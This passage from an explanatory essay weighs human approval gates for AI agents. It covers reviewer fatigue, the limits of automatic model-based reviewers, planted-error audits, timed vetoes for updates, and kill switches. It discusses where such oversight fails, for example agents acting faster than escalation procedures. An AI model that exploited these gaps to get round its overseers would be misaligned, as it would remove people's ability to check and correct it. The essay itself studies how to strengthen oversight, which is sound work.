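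Members of an industry group she co-chairs had raised similar doubts in February. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), they expected human oversight to come under more strain as firms move agents from back offices into markets. They also said agents could act faster than the usual procedures for referring a problem upwards. These were the members' own views, not the Bank's policy.

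The case for human gates rests partly on the limits of testing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers can't list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so someone has to judge its behaviour while it runs. An automatic reviewer can do some of this, but it is often a learned model with gaps in its own training. In the study of 1,053 testers, auto mode faced commands that the experimenters already knew were dangerous, whereas a person may recognise a danger that nobody has listed.

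The case against requiring human approval is that it can shift blame without preventing much harm. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies and policymakers tell users to check an agent's work but give them hardly any means of doing so. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that if an AI system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter.

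A reviewer with 29 seconds for each alert may approve an order that overfills the warehouse. The record will then contain her name and the time she clicked, but probably not the manager's decision to hire ten reviewers for a job that needed 42.

Mitchell and colleagues would keep human oversight, but they want developers to build in pauses at important moments and interfaces that help people regain an understanding of the situation. They think employers should rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue, and preserve their skills. These proposals address the blame problem by giving the company more of the work, but there is limited evidence that they would improve detection. For instance, the new interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

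A company could also test its own approval process by planting a few known errors and recording how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 14%, managers can no longer claim that human approval makes the system safe. Bainbridge warned against increasing the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. So the planted errors should be rare, and reviewers should know that the company uses them.

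The arithmetic and the experiments support Breeden's view that people can't usefully approve everything. They are weaker evidence against requiring approval for a few important actions, because most of the agent studies tested frequent, minor decisions. But wrong suggestions also misled the radiologists, who were experts making serious judgements, so people approving rare actions also need independent information. Even Anthropic, which promotes auto mode as safer than typical manual approval, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

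### When waiting does harm

A warehouse that holds 90,000 cans and sells 10,000 a day can safely delay an order from Friday evening until Monday morning. If a heatwave raises sales to 30,000 a day, the same delay could leave the warehouse almost empty before the next delivery.

Breeden warned that attackers can study a newly released security update to find the weakness it repairs, so a bank that waits for approval may be exposed in the meantime. But installing updates quickly is also risky. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted organisations' computers. A bank could install an update on a few machines first, then on the rest unless someone vetoed it within a set time, so that the remaining machines wouldn't stay vulnerable if nobody answered.

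Even a decision to stop a system can need careful review, because a person whose only control is a stop button may cause harm whether or not they use it. Members of the Bank of England's group gave the example of a kill switch that shuts down a faulty system but also delays payments across the financial system.

Bainbridge based the choice between manual and automatic shutdown on how long the process can be left alone. If it can run for several minutes while an operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is possible. When there is slightly less time, a well-practised response may give the operator time to think. For failures that develop within seconds, she considered a reliable automatic response necessary, whatever it cost. She concluded that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.
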